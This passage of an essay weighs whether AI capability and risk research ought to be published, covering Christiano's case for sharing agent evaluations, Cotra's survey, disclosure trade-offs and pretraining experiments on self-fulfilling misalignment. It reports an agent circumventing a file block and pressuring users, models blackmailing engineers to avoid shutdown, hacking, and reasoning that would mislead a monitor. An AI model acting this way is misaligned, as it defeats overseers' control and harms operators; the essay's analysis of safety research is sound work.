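The best objection comes from historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such mavericks may have done more good than harm overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that some bias towards acting was a useful correction. Nothing comparable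 discourages a programmer from uploading an agent today. Ellsberg's documents were also of little use for building a weapon, unlike working code.

### Christiano's case for sharing

ARC Evals withheld its detailed agent records in August 2023, against advice Paul Christiano had published in July. Christiano wrote at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He wanted researchers to share their test tasks, their results and frank accounts of what agents did well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

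Christiano's main argument was that people handle AI more safely when they know what it can do. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, or will wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI systems can do. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

Sharing would also speed up AI somewhat, but he made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from the speedup. People who build language models already have good intuitions about them, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The builders were also working so hard that a little more enthusiasm would add little. Many ideas about agents were bound to come out anyway. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it did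 better when it wrote out its reasoning.

Christiano also claimed, more controversially, that faster progress in language-model agents was roughly neutral for safety and perhaps good. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he valued people's ability to read an agent's steps. He argued that when the scaffold does more of the work, a less powerful model can reach the same level of ability, and a less powerful model is less likely to hide bad intentions. He thought even the models of 2023 would avoid any step people would find unacceptable.

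His other reason was the overhang that had worried Zvi Mowshowitz. Companies were spending billions of dollars on models and far less on agents, so a later rush of investment in agents could produce a sudden jump. Christiano put rough numbers on the trade:

1. Better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now.
2. This uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later, so later progress slows by about half a day.
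3. A day of safety research is worth perhaps twice as much once AI is powerful, because researchers can study the dangerous systems directly.
4. The half day gained later is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 early day, and the trade breaks even.

Christiano thought late days were worth even more for policy, which would make the trade worthwhile. But he considered any figure from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for the second step. The trade loses the whole day at 0 and gains the equivalent of 0.8 days at 0.9. Nobody has measured this figure or the relative value of early and late days. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents and recommended against it as a safety strategy.

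### The objection from reinforcement learning

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that agents would not stay readable. He pointed out that AutoGPT did not work and that dividing a task into parts had not yet helped models much. He expected companies to get better agents through reinforcement learning instead, by letting a model attempt whole tasks in complicated, game-like environments and rewarding it for success. A model trained this way can learn any method that earns the reward, including planning that never appears in its written output. Habryka considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it, but he still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

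Christiano answered by predicting a widening gap between a model's immediate answers and the ones it reached by writing out its reasoning and using tools. He also expected models trained by reward to keep dividing tasks into steps that people could follow, and expected training on whole tasks to make at most a marginal difference to performance.

He was wrong about the last point. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in agents to training models to plan and use tools. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes the same change and cites an Epoch AI analysis, which suggested that this kind of training would grow from 1–10% of the computing power to about half by 2026. It also reports that when the software company Replit told an agent not to edit a critical file, the agent edited it anyway. When Replit blocked its access,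 the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, and then tried to talk users into making the edit.

Christiano was more accurate about written reasoning, which remains central to how the best agents work. Companies also read it for signs of trouble, and OpenAI began reading it more closely after its models broke into Hugging Face. But readable steps have protected people less than he hoped. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real, which is hard to reconcile with his view that models would avoid steps people find unacceptable. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning would have misled a monitor.

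The argument that faster progress in agents is harmless has therefore lost much of its support, but the argument for sharing measurements has held up better. Christiano pointed out that a reader could accept the argument for sharing while rejecting his view of agents, as Habryka did. METR's later results led Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo to move their forecasts earlier, so published measurements inform at least some of the people who study the risks.

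One commenter thought the measurements could be dangerous too, because companies might compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare.

### Cotra's survey of 47 colleagues

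In September 2023, before Open Philanthropy called for proposals for agent benchmarks, Cotra sent a short survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years. She wanted to check whether Open Philanthropy was about to fall victim to the unilateralist's curse. She told the recipients she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed this harm.

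The main question was whether running this request for proposals would be "positive or negative" overall, leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Thirty people replied.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 instinctively liked the plan, and 11 felt torn.

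Only one person leaned against it, and Cotra did not publish their reasons. The most sceptical published answer came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who chose "no idea". He thought tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. Even if a test did find a dangerous ability, he saw no workable plan for what to do next. He would have preferred to put effort into hard limits on how capable AI could become. Habryka leaned positive, but he thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training an advanced model in many game environments and probably good to fund smaller training runs costing less than about $1 million.

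Soares's doubt about the next step has held up fairly well, since Anthropic dropped its replication threshold just as its models were acquiring the ability to replicate. He was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody would react, because Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against other dangers.

Even if all 17 people who did not answer had been opposed, a majority would still have been in favour, with 25 for, 18 against and 4 undecided. The choice of which 47 people to ask matters more. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI, but all of them had made a career of AI risk. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund some of their employers, including Bostrom's institute, and people may hesitate to tell a funder that its plan is harmful. Cotra's husband, Christiano, also replied.

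Most respondents said their views were largely independent, but people who read the same arguments can make the same mistakes. Habryka said he had learned much of his thinking on the subject from Eliezer Yudkowsky and people around MIRI. Bostrom and colleagues had asked whether such a vote should include everyone affected, not only those who could act. A vote that broad would have included people with no stake in the field, who might have worried less about AI or wanted it stopped altogether.

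The respondents also voted on paying for tests. Their answers do not show what they would have thought of publishing AutoGPT's code, which anyone can run and does not measure anything.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to judge whether a particular publication helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker gains little from the publication if they already have the knowledge, would soon find it themselves, or lack the skill and resources to use it. The same is true of a defender, who also needs a working fix and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

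Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can usually repair the flaw within weeks and many computers install the repair automatically. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker, wait, and then publish. Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publishing the design of a new virus would be much worse if nobody could make a vaccine for it.

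Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI took the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field to argue for openness. Two master's students built and published their own version of the model to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with computer security fit AI poorly, because many harms from AI cannot be fixed quickly. They expected openness to improve security less in AI than in software.

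OpenClaw and Moltbook provide an example of each kind. Moltbook's team fixed the flaw in its database within hours of hearing from Wiz, so Wiz's later description of it couldn't help anyone break in. Nobody has a general fix for prompt injection, so a detailed recipe for a new attack could help criminals for years. Users still need to know about the danger, or they will keep giving agents access to their email. An author can warn them without supplying the recipe. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing such options instead of choosing between full publication and silence.

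A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to have thought of it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". The state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 were probably too capable to need the Illinois papers, and most petty criminals in 2024 could not have built an agent from them. As models get better at programming, more people fall into this zone and publishing a description becomes more like publishing code, because a person with little skill can give a published outline to a coding agent and ask for a working program.

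Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. If everyone in a field reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. But they take into account the chance that an attacker would discover the idea independently, because no agreement among researchers could prevent that.

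AutoGPT falls somewhere between these cases. Toran Bruce Richards, who built it, was a game developer and not part of a research field with shared rules, and Yohei Nakajima built something similar the same week. A norm among AI researchers would not have stopped either of them, though it might have stopped a university group from publishing a set of hacking prompts that few others could have written.

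This framework covers deliberate misuse and fits a general speed-up in AI less well. If a published design helps every company build more capable agents, there is no single attacker to compare with a defender. Most of the worry about AutoGPT and *Situational Awareness* was about this kind of general speed-up.

### MIRI's secrecy

MIRI restricted publication more than most organisations. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", as Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the rule that most results would "remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

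MIRI was trying to understand how an advanced AI could reason and pursue goals at all. Such insights might help people align an advanced AI, but they might also help someone else build one first. Soares also wanted researchers to follow an idea wherever it led without worrying about whether it would be safe to share.

MIRI's policy reversed the usual burden of proof by keeping an idea secret unless somebody made a case for publishing it. This helps protect against the unilateralist's curse, in which one optimist is enough to release a harmful idea, but it also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes or building on good work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful if only because it would produce data on the policy's effects. It has produced little that outsiders can use, since they can't tell whether MIRI held back something dangerous or nothing important.

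The harm from secrecy was easier to see in 2023. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote that some people had expected programs like AutoGPT, but that their arrival seemed to surprise many alignment researchers. Meanwhile, engineers who wanted to build agents were discussing them openly. If only cautious people stay quiet, they do little to slow the builders and leave people working on safeguards less time to prepare.

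MIRI later moved towards policy and public outreach, which readers discussed in the comments on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. Its leaders then published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A builder would learn little from the book's story of Sable, so publishing it was less of a reversal than it seems.

### Warnings in the training data

Sketches now reach language models as well as people, because companies train the models on huge collections of internet text, which include forum posts about scheming AI and stories such as *AI 2027*. In 2011 Bostrom described a "template hazard", the risk that someone copies a bad role model without noticing. He had people and organisations in mind, but the idea applies well to a system trained to continue text.

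Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, drew attention to the problem in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). When a prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model continues the text as that character. If most of the AI characters in its training text lie and resist shutdown, the most likely continuation may be to do the same. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the effect "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that much of the misbehaviour in recent models closely matched what people had predicted online. Those predictions may also have matched because they were correct, or because researchers find only what they look for.

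Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training. Transformer reports that the likely cause was transcripts that researchers had published from an earlier experiment on deception. Anthropic had to train the model further to remove the behaviour.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of Turner's hypothesis. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is small by current standards. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens of text, and the versions differed only in what that text contained about AI:

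- The ordinary version learned from unfiltered text.
- For the filtered version, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines.
- For the third version, they added artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly. These made up about 1% of the text.
- For the fourth, they added a similar amount in which the AI behaves well, often after considering the bad option.

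Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published texts on AI safety. In one, drawn from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor, the model chooses whether to make its own successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

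| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate by six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on new ones. Random choice would give a rate of 50%, so even the model trained on these stories showed no real preference for misbehaviour, while the fall to 9% shows a clear preference for behaving well.

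Companies also train a model further before releasing it, so the researchers gave all four versions the same additional training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model that had seen extra stories of bad AI throughout its original training also behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that the later training discouraged. When the researchers instead added the bad stories only near the end of the original training, some of the harm persisted.

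These results are weak evidence of what one more warning would do. The filter removed almost all talk of AI, so nobody can tell how much of the 14-point improvement came from losing sketches and how much from losing film villains or news reports. The models were also tested on choosing between two answers, which is very different from running as an agent for hours, something models this small can't do. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and they left out reinforcement learning, the part of modern training that Habryka had expected to shape agents most.

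The amount of text also matters. At 400 words a page, the 165 pages of *Situational Awareness* come to about 88,000 tokens. The researchers got their six-point rise by adding about 5.5 billion tokens of stories about bad AI, more than 60,000 times as much. People quote and discuss a famous sketch, which increases its share of the text on the internet, but that share is probably still tiny.

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded similarly to critics who told it to stop writing about AI takeover. It called any one story "a drop in the ocean" and argued that later training matters much more than the text a model first learns from. It noted that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, although Claude's training text is full of such machines. It also cited an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a cheat made the model cheat more, until ordinary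 later training removed most of the effect.

Later work at Anthropic supports only part of that reply. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without the tools an agent uses. The researchers concluded that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI from its original training text, probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Later training therefore matters more, but only in the kinds of situations it covers, and agents continually encounter new kinds.

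The same researchers cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with fairly few resources, by training it on invented stories about AI that behaves admirably and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Neither the stories nor the documents were specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements of this kind survived reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues had not tested.

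A company can add such stories to its training data, or filter out the worst examples, without asking anyone to stop publishing. Authors can help most with material like the transcripts that Claude 4 apparently imitated, which showed a particular model deceiving people at length. They could label these files so that companies can easily leave them out of training while people can still read them in full.
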